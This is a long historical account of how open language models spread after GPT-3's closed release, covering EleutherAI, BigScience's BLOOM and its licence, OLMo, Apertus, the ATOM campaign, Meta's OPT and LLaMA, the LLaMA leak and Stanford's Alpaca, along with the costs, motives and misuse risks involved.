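The volunteers thought of the GPT-Neo models as practice and left them on their hard drives for months before releasing them. They were surprised when people downloaded the models over 100,000 times.

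EleutherAI trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, in about five weeks. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) put its accuracy on common tests close to that of a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI also found GPT-J similar to Curie, a mid-sized model that OpenAI was selling through its API. The public therefore had an equivalent to the smaller versions of GPT-3 about a year after the paper.

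GPT-NeoX-20B took longer because of a worldwide chip shortage. In April 2021 Leahy told Shevlane that the hundreds of GPUs CoreWeave had ordered were not arriving. The machines were ready that autumn, but the training run crashed more than once because the volunteers kept forgetting to clear the storage it was filling. They finished in late January 2022 and published the weights on 9 February, 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was then the largest English language model that anyone could download. The Decoder's *GPT-3 alternative* describes its test scores as close to those of the largest GPT-3, but Ben Cottier judged it clearly worse in his study of GPT-3's spread for Rethink Priorities.

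In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy team during the GPT-2 release, criticised Google for publishing principles for responsible AI while helping others release models that raised ethical problems, arguing that this let it avoid responsibility for them. A member of EleutherAI replied that the head of Google's free programme knew exactly what the group was doing. Microsoft, which held the exclusive licence to GPT-3, also helped, probably unintentionally. The volunteers used its free DeepSpeed software library to split the training of GPT-NeoX-20B across many GPUs.

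### Three arguments for publishing

In mid-2021, EleutherAI defended its plans in a post called *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which makes three arguments.

EleutherAI thought the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a scaled-up GPT-3. GPT-3 had been around for a year without causing a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of its size could not end the world. This gave safety researchers a chance to study such models before larger ones became dangerous. They need a model's weights to work out what it is doing internally, and they need large models to study abilities that are hard to notice in small ones, such as learning a task from a few examples.

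The group was right that an API is no substitute for this research. In 2022, for example, Biderman and two others developed a way of reading a model's provisional answer partway through its calculation, which nobody can do from the finished text. It is less clear that researchers needed a model as big as GPT-3. The largest model in Pythia, the set of models that was EleutherAI's main contribution to this research, has 13 billion parameters. The group also offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by its second retrospective.

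The argument would also justify giving weights to researchers rather than publishing them for everyone. But developers who vet applicants usually favour people with university posts, and many of EleutherAI's members would have struggled to get access.

EleutherAI attributed more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3's release to the paper. It argued that OpenAI had shown that a simple method works if you spend enough on it, and that well-funded groups could now do the same. According to the post, OpenAI estimated its lead at about six months at best. EleutherAI reasoned that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. It added that the most dangerous 1% of actors would probably cause more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them.

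The first part of this is largely correct for large companies. DeepMind had a better model seven months after the paper. But when EleutherAI wrote the post, the biggest model its volunteers had trained was about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3, and they never trained one of the full size. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after the paper, the only known developers of models like GPT-3 were AI companies with over $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one. OpenAI's paper spread the capability to perhaps a dozen rich organisations, most of which kept their models private.

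The claim about dangerous actors is a guess, and it supports EleutherAI's case only if the most dangerous actors are also rich. A state with its own AI laboratory could ignore OpenAI's restrictions, but a gang of fraudsters that could not train a model could easily download one.

EleutherAI's third argument was that secrecy does not provide security against propaganda and fake news. The group compared language models to Photoshop, which also made deception easier but did not lead society to ban image editing. It said people needed to study the attacks and develop defences. It thought companies were putting on a show of safety by charging for access while cheap human troll farms carried on as before.

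OpenAI had published how GPT-3 worked, so withholding the trained model did not rely on secrecy in the computer-security sense of hoping that nobody finds out how a system works. Withholding a trained model can still be an effective barrier, because a language model costs far less to run than to train. GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars to develop. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API, and about $240 in compute for someone running BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size released in 2022. To match 1% of the text on Twitter for a year, a propagandist with BLOOM would need about $160,000 for compute and $250,000 for staff.

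The $4,000 would not have deterred many propagandists, but OpenAI's reviewers might have, so publishing the weights removes an obstacle for moderately funded groups. EleutherAI's stronger point is that a delay is useful only if someone uses it to build defences, and researchers outside a few companies could do little of that without a model to work on.

EleutherAI accepted that some models should stay private. If it had a model of unprecedented size, say one quadrillion parameters, or about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, it "would not release it", because nobody could know what such a system might do. Its case for releasing a copy depended on somebody else having already built the original and nothing terrible having happened, so it did not support publishing the most advanced model of the day. The group did not say what it would do with models between 175 billion and a quadrillion parameters.

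### How models like GPT-3 spread

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities covers GPT-3 and eight similar models in detail. It took about 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022. Cottier read published material and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it generated text by predicting what comes next and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Seven of the nine models met this definition.

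Meta published the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% below GPT-3's on average across 14 tests. Cottier's best estimates for the two projects, with 90% confidence intervals, are as follows.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
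| All compute, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the saving came from Meta's newer NVIDIA chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had.

Twenty-three months is, if anything, an underestimate of the wait. Meta gave the OPT-175B weights only to researchers it approved, so the public had to wait at least until BLOOM came out that summer. In mid-November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 yet had weights available for immediate download. If we count from when OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier estimates was four months before it did, the delay was at least 27 months.

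The main obstacle for developers was compute, which Cottier estimated cost an average project about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text. The second obstacle was a lack of skill, which money can partly make up for. With $10 million to spend on compute, about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training fairly large models could have copied GPT-3, because they could afford mistakes. With $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have done it.

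EleutherAI also faced smaller obstacles. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-NeoX-20B came two months later because OpenAI and others had not published suitable training code, and another month later because of missing data. The volunteers saved about a month by copying the training settings in OpenAI's paper. The lack of code delayed Meta, a large company, by only about two weeks.

Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3 sped up the development of similar models more than donated compute and free software did, though its effect is the hardest to measure. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward work on larger models at both Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Both already had the engineers, data and computers, but lacked confidence that a much bigger model would be worth the money. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier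 that his colleagues had already begun scaling up their models but that GPT-3 gave the organisation a push.

That evidence is thin, because Cottier could not tell whether the push came from gossip before the paper, the paper itself or excitement over the API. In any case, none of these is an effect of withholding the weights. Google and DeepMind wanted to know whether the approach worked, and they would have learned that at least as quickly if OpenAI had published everything.

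The same reasoning suggests that keeping a model secret slows its spread more than announcing it and restricting access. OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by an estimated four months, and DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher, its answer to GPT-3, for about nine. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, without estimating by how much. This is plausible, since a rival waiting for proof that something works probably loses some time with each month the proof is withheld. But a lab can stay quiet only while it believes nobody else is about to announce the same thing, which was why Cameron found the months before publication so uncomfortable. Cottier suspects OpenAI had more time than it thought, since without its papers others would probably have taken another six months to make the same discovery.

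Cottier acknowledges that many of the study's estimates could be off by a factor of several in either direction, and that all the cases come from one kind of AI over about two years. Many conclusions, including the ranking of obstacles, rest on argument and intuition. The study also covers only models that developers had announced, so it misses any secret ones. The dates and the list of who published what are much more reliable than the explanations, and they are enough to show that the public waited about two years.

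### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

By July 2021 EleutherAI's volunteers had written code that could train a model of GPT-3's full size, but they were waiting for GPUs. Black told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had supplied more GPUs, though after reading Cottier's doubts he put the chance at 40% to 50%. The group had spent none of its own money on compute for GPT-NeoX-20B, so its sponsor's hardware limited what it could train.

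Training GPT-NeoX-20B took roughly 15% as much computation as training GPT-3. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. That works out to about 3.15 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and 4.8 × 10²² for GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens.

EleutherAI's model may have been limited more by the amount of text it was trained on than by its number of parameters. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Using DeepMind's formula, Cottier calculated that a 15-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens should roughly match GPT-3 with a third of the compute. EleutherAI's model was larger than that but had been trained on only a third as much text. The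 volunteers had noticed that it kept improving when they continued training after it had gone through the whole Pile, though they did not yet know why. To match GPT-3, they would have needed a far larger dataset and more than twice the compute they used.

EleutherAI also ran short of people. Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who lost interest, missed deadlines or never did the work they had taken on. After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, most of the group's leaders left for paid jobs. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI admits that members sometimes wondered in the spring and summer of 2022 whether the group was finished. Biderman concluded that it was hard to teach people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then ask them to work for free.

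She reorganised EleutherAI as a non-profit research institute with paid staff, which it formally became in early 2023. By then it had less reason to build large models. At the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied as the sixth-largest model anyone could download, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. The group wrote that it had trained models only because researchers needed access to them, and that it could now do the research it had wanted to do from the start. Pythia, released in December 2022, is a set of models of many sizes that researchers use to study how a model changes during training.

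The group still copied closed models when it saw a need. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a model good at mathematics, but did not let mathematicians use it. The following year, Biderman told a workshop that EleutherAI and others were reproducing Minerva, and a dozen academics thanked her afterwards. EleutherAI and its collaborators released their first mathematics models later in 2023.

Leahy's opinions moved in the other direction. He had defended publishing GPT-3, but by 2021 he was already angry with OpenAI for creating it. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3, most researchers had thought it silly to try to improve models just by making them bigger, and that this had usefully slowed the field. By proving them wrong, he said, OpenAI had done "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". In March 2022 he launched Conjecture, a company that works on keeping powerful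 AI under human control. EleutherAI had held nearly all its discussions in public, and he started Conjecture partly to have staff who would keep dangerous findings private.

His position is more consistent than it may look. He objected to OpenAI showing that the method worked, and thought that once it had, keeping the model from researchers achieved little. But EleutherAI's popular models, data and training code also drew people into building larger models, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the field to slow down.

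### Whether withholding GPT-3 backfired

OpenAI provoked people by keeping GPT-3 closed. EleutherAI started a month after the API opened, its members complained about access, and it stopped building large models for general use once other groups were publishing them. If its members had wanted only fun or prestige, they would have had no reason to stop then, although losing most of its leaders that year would also have slowed the group down.

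The volunteers also published everything they could, including weights, data and code, but they could not build an equivalent of the full GPT-3. The first public equivalents came from Meta and from a collaboration that used a French state supercomputer, and both would have had reasons to build one without EleutherAI. Withholding the full GPT-3 gave OpenAI about two years, roughly as Shevlane's compute moat would predict. The smaller versions are a partial exception, since GPT-J gave the public a comparable model in half that time.

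The effect on later models is harder to judge. EleutherAI produced a dataset, training software and a widely used tool for testing language models, all of which made the next open model easier to build. It says its models have been downloaded over 100 million times and that its members helped start or build BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. If OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020, many of these people would probably have spent their time adapting it and never learned to train a large model themselves. But far more people would have had a strong model to practise on, and some of them would have built their own.

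Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's three founders, and Ben Wang, who built GPT-J, went to work for OpenAI, taking some of the experience gained on open projects with them.

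## BigScience's BLOOM and the public programmes that followed (2021–2026)

EleutherAI's volunteers trained models of up to 20 billion parameters on donated hardware. BigScience, a research collaboration, then trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022. It was the first model of GPT-3's full size that anyone could download. Public bodies in Switzerland and the United States have since funded open models too, for some of the same reasons.

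### How BigScience began

In late 2020 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, began talking to two people from France's public computing agencies about using the Jean Zay supercomputer for AI research. Stéphane Requena worked for GENCI, which builds the country's research supercomputers, and Pierre-François Lavallée for IDRIS, which runs Jean Zay. The machine had close to 2,700 GPUs. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, write that the talks quickly turned to training a language model with about 100 billion parameters. The group objected that companies trained existing models of that size privately, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models were most likely to hurt. In this account, the talks began with the supercomputer, and the objection to closed models helped decide how to use it.

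BigScience formally started in January 2021 with a request for a large grant of computing time. The applicants wanted people outside the richest American companies to help build and examine a model about the size of GPT-3. The project opened to the public in May 2021 as a year-long workshop. Its 10 working groups grew to 30 and covered law, data, energy use and bias as well as engineering.

Over 1,200 people registered, from more than 70 countries by Hugging Face's count, but that count overstates how widely the work was shared. Akiki and colleagues mapped 308 participants who made at least one traceable contribution, and they lived in 38 countries.

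### Which of its reasons answered closed models

Wolf and six other organisers made their case in VentureBeat while the project was running. They objected that GPT-3 and models like it "are private", so most universities could not study their abilities, limits or biases, and that companies trained their models on mostly English web text. They preferred the approach of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where scientists from many countries share a particle accelerator that no university could afford alone.

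The other partners stressed transparency. The CNRS, France's national research organisation, called the big models "black boxes" in *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. Hugging Face said in *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) that it was releasing BLOOM "to change this status quo", in which a few industrial laboratories had full access to such models.

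One way to sort these reasons is to ask which would have survived if OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020.

| Reason | Would it have survived? |
|---|---|
| Researchers need a large model to study | No |
| Nobody outside knows how companies train their models | Mostly, since weights don't reveal the training text |
| Companies neglect most languages | Yes |
| Training costs too much for one university, so scientists should share, as at CERN | Yes |
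| France wants a strong AI industry and a use for its supercomputer | Yes |

Only the demand for access is clearly a reaction to withholding. The people who controlled the funding hardly mentioned closed models. In the CNRS announcement, the minister for digital affairs said BLOOM would let innovators develop new applications, the research minister was proud that French AI was hosting an international project, and GENCI's chief executive praised the supercomputer.

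GPT-3 clearly influenced BLOOM's design. BigScience asked for computing time to build a model of similar size, planned for up to 210 billion parameters and ended with 176 billion, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. If GPT-3 had been free to download, the group might well have spent its grant on adapting it to other languages, or on a smaller multilingual model. France would probably have paid for a large public AI project on Jean Zay either way.

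### How BigScience built BLOOM

BigScience gathered 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. It asked permission where it could, for instance from the newspaper *Le Monde*. It had also hoped to set up an international organisation to look after such data on behalf of its owners, but ran out of time. The supercomputer's schedule set the deadline for preparing the text, so groups that should have worked one after another had to work in parallel.

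The organisers chose the languages deliberately but found little text in many of them. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) reports that English made up 30% of the training text, simplified Chinese 16%, French 13%, and Spanish and program code 11% each. The 22 sub-Saharan African languages add up to about 435 megabytes, or 0.03%, and more than half of that is Swahili. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, had 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. BLOOM therefore did much more for large languages that companies had treated as secondary, such as French, Spanish and Arabic, than for small ones. It was the first model with over 100 billion parameters for almost all of its languages.

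BLOOM's training ran for 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022. The CNRS and GENCI funded it with a compute grant that Hugging Face valued at €3 million. Ignoring the difference between euros and dollars, that is more than Ben Cottier's estimate of the cost of Meta's final training run for OPT-175B, and about a quarter of his estimate for GPT-3's.

BigScience published BLOOM on 12 July 2022, just over 25 months after the GPT-3 paper and two months after Meta began sharing OPT-175B with researchers it approved. Anyone who accepted the licence could download BLOOM. BigScience also released partly trained versions, the training log and a catalogue of the data, which made BLOOM much easier to study than OpenAI's or Meta's model.

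### What the licence can and cannot enforce

BigScience's legal and ethics group wrote the Responsible AI License (RAIL), a new kind of contract, for BLOOM. It lets people run, change and share the model, provided they avoid a list of forbidden uses. They may not use BLOOM to break the law, spread verifiably false information to hurt others, or predict whether someone will commit a crime. BigDATAwire's *BLOOM Large Language Model Breaks Down the Walled Garden* (2022) also lists interpreting medical results and making fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights among the forbidden uses.

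Anyone who releases a modified version of the model must impose at least the same restrictions on its users, and *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that the definition of a derivative also covers models made by distillation. The restrictions do not apply to the source code, because BigScience had obtained it on ordinary open-source terms.

BigScience cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine, so these restrictions depend on the courts. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online. It is unclear whether the victim, BigScience or the company that improved the model could sue over the breach of the licence. Mitchell compares this with a case against the television maker Vizio. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that had bought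 some of Vizio's televisions, claims the right to enforce the licence of the software inside them, although it did not write that software.

The licence can still influence people who have something to lose. A company with lawyers will probably not build a product for reading medical tests on BLOOM, and a cloud provider can cite the terms when it refuses a customer. An anonymous fraudster has no reason to care about them. So the RAIL restrains respectable firms, most of which OpenAI's reviewers would have approved, much better than it restrains the spammers and propagandists those reviewers were looking for.

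BLOOM's licence restricts how the model can be used, so it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on fields of use. After the release, many people asked whether the model was open at all, and BigScience renamed the licence OpenRAIL to make clear that people could share the model freely. Other developers took up the idea of use restrictions. Stability AI used a similar licence for Stable Diffusion, and Meta put behavioural restrictions in its terms for Llama 2.

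### How good BLOOM was, and who used it

BigScience Workshop calls BLOOM's results competitive and reports that they improved after further training on a mixture of tasks. BLOOM's performance in English was ordinary. HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford University, gave each model five worked examples before every question. BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, less accurate than OPT-175B, and further behind the improved GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling by then. This is what one would expect from a model that spent 70% of its training on other languages and code.

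BLOOM therefore gave the public a model as good as the 2020 version of GPT-3 after a two-year wait, but by then OpenAI's paying customers had moved to a better one.

Few people could run the full BLOOM model at home. Hugging Face recommended eight A100s, then NVIDIA's leading data-centre chips, and offered everyone else a free online service on computing power that Google had donated. In a 2022 study of BLOOM's energy use, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat counted 230,768 requests over 18 days to a copy running on a cloud server, or about 13,000 a day. A year earlier, GPT-3 had been writing billions of words a day for OpenAI's customers.

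Hugging Face had described BLOOM as "the seed of a living family of models", but developers soon built on something else. The timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, seven months after BLOOM. LLaMA came in sizes that fit on one or a few GPUs. Size still matters a great deal to users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models released since ChatGPT and found that those with under 10 billion parameters account for roughly three quarters of downloads.

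### OLMo and undisclosed training data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle non-profit that had helped build Grover in 2019, released its first OLMo model in early 2024. By then anyone could download strong models from Meta and others, so lack of access to weights was no longer much of a reason to build a new one. Ai2 objected that those who released weights withheld the rest. In a passage about models for controlling robots in its June 2026 newsletter, Ai2 complained that some teams release weights, fewer release training data, and almost none release enough for others to reproduce the model.

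Ai2 publishes OLMo's training text, its code and versions of the model saved during training. A researcher who finds that OLMo makes an odd claim can search the text for its source, then train a version without that text. Neither is possible with an ordinary open-weight model. In *Farewell Ai2*, written for Interconnects in June 2026 as he left the institute, Nathan Lambert mentions visiting a top university where many graduate students were building on OLMo.

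Ai2's largest outside support came in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded it a combined $152 million to build open models for science. That is about fifty times BLOOM's grant, though it covers several years of work and more than one model. NVIDIA is another chip maker that has paid for open models, as Google did for the students who copied GPT-2. Lambert explains in a newsletter, *Interconnects* (2026), that NVIDIA gains from having many smaller developers because a few large companies that dominated AI could design their own chips and reduce its profits. He expected some of NVIDIA's support for open models to end after Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned in November 2026.

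Lambert, who had led the later stages of OLMo's training, wrote that the models were "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of their size. He added that fully open recipes for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, were about as far behind as they had ever been. This is because the newest methods need far more compute than those of two years ago and because many senior scientists have left for closed laboratories.

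### Apertus and Swiss independence

The Swiss model Apertus came out on 2 September 2025. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The telecoms company Swisscom is a partner. The Swiss public therefore pays for most of it, through the universities and the supercomputer.

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes the model as a foundation for "Sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and change without relying on foreign suppliers, and says that all of its data, code and methods are documented and reproducible. An earlier version of the site also said that the team had built Apertus to meet the EU's AI Act by leaving out websites that object to AI training and removing personal data. The team does not name a company whose secrecy provoked it. Closed models matter to the argument for sovereignty mainly because they are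 foreign, and a Chinese open-weight model would not satisfy it either, since outsiders cannot check what went into it.

Like BLOOM, Apertus is promoted for its language coverage. The team trained it on more than 1,000 languages, against BLOOM's 46. A version adapted for the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino does the cantonal administration's in-house translation. Apertus also became much better in 2026 at translating into Romansh, which about one in two hundred Swiss people speak as their main language. According to *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article in the Swiss trade magazine *Persönlich*, the Romansh language association credits its own translation system with part of the improvement. A company would have had little commercial reason to improve translation into Romansh.

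Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its makers call it competitive with the best open models of those sizes, but Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that it has found real uses but is still limited by weakness on key tasks. It had more than four million downloads in its first year, while Alibaba's Qwen models, the most popular open-weight family, had 153.6 million in February 2026 alone. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated software fetches the same file repeatedly, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference in use.

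The Apertus team has little contact with ordinary users, so it lacks the steady feedback that commercial chatbots collect. In September 2026 it agreed to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, the Swiss privacy company Proton's assistant, as Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports.

### The ATOM project and Chinese open weights

Lambert started the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) project in August 2025, while he was still at Ai2. It is a campaign with a list of signatures and has no laboratory or funds of its own. Its founding text, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, complains that America's best models had become more closed, and that Meta was the only large American company still regularly releasing its best ones. It also complains that American researchers and businesses were coming to depend on Chinese models, because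 at least five Chinese laboratories were publishing models as good as the best American open model or better.

Lambert worried that Chinese models might contain backdoors, write insecure code or give censored answers. He also thought that whichever country supplies the standard open models gains influence over research. The ATOM project's supporters could already download excellent models but disliked where they came from, unlike EleutherAI's volunteers in 2020, who wanted a model that nobody would release. American secrecy was part of the reason for the ATOM campaign, but the campaign would have been much less urgent without the Chinese releases.

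The text recommends that the United States maintain at least one laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more of the best GPUs. Lambert estimated that the chips would cost at least $100 million, and wanted companies, philanthropists and government to share the bill. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks talent is a bigger problem than money, and Lambert agrees. The most talented people already work at a few closed companies, and Google, Meta and xAI have all at times fallen behind Chinese laboratories that spent less.

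It is hard to say how much ATOM has achieved. In September 2026 a House subcommittee passed a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to support American open models, according to the office of its author, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). In October Lambert founded Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on post-training. The best news for the campaign came on 1 December, when Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about long-term dependence on China. ATOM had made the same argument, but Amazon's customers could have reached it without the campaign.

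### How far the programmes trail in 2026

Lambert measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding when a closed model first beat its score on a general index of ability. By this method, Ergo was about six months behind the closed frontier when Amazon released it. American open-weight models had usually been eight to nine months behind, and Chinese ones four to six. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models from any country trail by 4.4 months, based instead on the length of tasks that models can finish.

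Neither OLMo nor Apertus is near the top of the open models, so both must trail the closed frontier by more than these figures. The larger Apertus model has about a fourteenth as many parameters as Ergo.

| Programme | Closure it objects to | Who pays | Best model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Developers who publish weights without the training data | Ai2, with $152 million from the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA | Far behind, even among models of its size |
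| Apertus | Foreign models that nobody can inspect or control | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre, with Swisscom as a partner | 70 billion parameters, weak on some key tasks |
| ATOM | Closed American models, which leave users dependent on Chinese open ones | Nobody yet | None of its own; the best American open model is six months behind |

### Whether they spread dangerous capability

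BLOOM did more than any of these other models to release something that a developer was deliberately withholding. Until July 2022, a propagandist who wanted to avoid OpenAI's reviewers could not download a model of GPT-3's size. By Cottier's estimates, running BLOOM was also far cheaper than using OpenAI's API. It would have most helped people working in French, Spanish or Arabic, where it had no rival of its size. Better language coverage can be misused like any other improvement, since a model that writes good Arabic for a university in Cairo also writes it for someone who wants to flood Egyptian social media. But BLOOM was mediocre, awkward to run and little used, so the practical increase in danger was probably small.

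OLMo and Apertus give attackers almost nothing new, because stronger open-weight models are free to download. They do spread knowledge of how to train models, which can improve other models too. In autumn 2024 Ai2 published Tülu 3, a recipe for post-training, and coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for one of its steps. In this step, the model tries many answers to a question, such as a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. Within a year this was among the busiest areas of AI research, and most of the academic work used Qwen models. Larger laboratories were already using similar methods privately, so Ai2 probably helped students and small companies much more than it advanced the most capable systems.

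Only ATOM's backers want an open model at the frontier. As long as American open models trail Chinese ones, a better American model changes who supplies attackers and defenders more than it changes what they can do. If an American laboratory took the lead, its model would let both do more. Lambert is less sure than he was that open models will not cause a disaster. In October 2026, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities, he wrote that he largely stood by that view but was nervous about it. He expects most companies to adopt open models faster than attackers do, because most attackers have fewer resources.

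## Meta's OPT and Llama models (2022–2026)

Meta had its own researchers and could pay for its own computing, whereas EleutherAI had to borrow hardware and BigScience needed a government grant. Meta could therefore copy a closed model as soon as its managers thought the copy was worth the money. It copied GPT-3 in 2022 and later became the best-known publisher of open-weight models. It began to pull back from open releases in 2025 and partly returned to them in 2026.

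### OPT-175B, a copy for approved researchers

Meta made much the same complaint as EleutherAI in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (3 May 2022), arguing that only a few rich laboratories had full access to large language models, so outsiders could do little about problems such as bias and toxic language. Zhang, Roller and colleagues write in *OPT* (2022) that they aimed to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance, and they kept most of its published settings.

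OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3 therefore shaped the project directly. But Meta might well have released some language models anyway, since it had already published several, including one with 13 billion parameters.

Meta also built on earlier open projects. It trained on parts of EleutherAI's Pile, leaving out those that made training unstable, and warned that the rest was full of duplicates. The team used NVIDIA's Megatron code to split the work across 992 GPUs.

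The most unusual part of the release was the logbook, a day-by-day record of what went wrong. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When the model's error rose sharply, the engineers went back to a saved version, lowered the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) and continued. They once tried a simpler training algorithm, but switched back when the model soon stopped improving.

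Companies seldom publish this kind of detail, which inexperienced teams lack. Anyone could read the logbook and use the training code, including people Meta would never have approved to download the model.

On 16 standard tests, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. It was much better at recognising hate speech and slightly more prone to stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues partly attributed both results to its training text, which included a lot of unmoderated Reddit discussion.

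Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the full model and could not use it commercially. By late July, more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested access, and Meta had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, about 300 of them universities, according to Meta (2022). Staff checked each application by hand and gave priority to people who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and described their project in detail.

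This screening kept a model of GPT-3's size from the general public for only ten weeks, because BigScience released BLOOM on 12 July.

### LLaMA and the leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Because DeepMind had found that developers were training models on too little text, Meta's researchers trained the two larger models on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests, despite being about a thirteenth of the size, and could run on a single GPU.

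Meta shared LLaMA much as it had shared OPT-175B. Researchers applied for access, Meta approved applications case by case, and the licence prohibited commercial use. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies and continued to grant researchers access.

Restricting access to trusted people fails as soon as one of them is careless or disloyal, and the risk grows with the number of people given access. LLaMA was also far more attractive to pirate than OPT-175B, which needed 16 data-centre GPUs to run. Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that ran the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

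Withholding the model delayed its spread by one week. Nobody had to train a new model, so the cost and skill that had held back replications of GPT-3 for two years were not obstacles.

### Alpaca

A raw language model such as LLaMA continues whatever text it receives and often responds badly to a direct request. OpenAI had solved this problem in its own products by training them further on examples of good answers, many written by paid workers. On 13 March 2023 a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, which showed that others could imitate the result cheaply.

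The Stanford group started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. It gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, an improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API, and had it produce 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. The group then trained the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours using eight GPUs, which cost less than $100.

Five of the students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This result overstates how close the two models were, because the judges had built Alpaca and most of the tasks were short. A few months later, researchers at Berkeley tested models of this kind and found that they picked up the stronger model's style but little of its knowledge or reasoning. Alpaca's training had made LLaMA better at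 following instructions and more pleasant to use, but not much more capable.

Alpaca is an early example of distillation from a closed model. The Stanford group needed only the closed model's answers, which any customer could buy. Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using those answers to build competing products. Stanford also took its public demo offline within days, citing costs and the model's tendency to make things up. But it had already published the 52,000 training examples and the code, and LLaMA's weights were circulating on file-sharing sites, so anyone could repeat the process.

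### Two copies of a half-open model

By April 2023 anyone willing to break Meta's licence could have LLaMA. Two groups then spent a great deal of computing on rebuilding it.

RedPajama began on 17 April. Together, a start-up that rents out computing for AI, led the project with several university groups. The group objected that the strongest models were either closed or, like LLaMA, limited to non-commercial research. They first recreated LLaMA's training text from the description in Meta's paper and published 1.2 trillion tokens of it. They then trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Summit, a US government supercomputer. The larger model performed somewhat worse than the LLaMA model of the same size.

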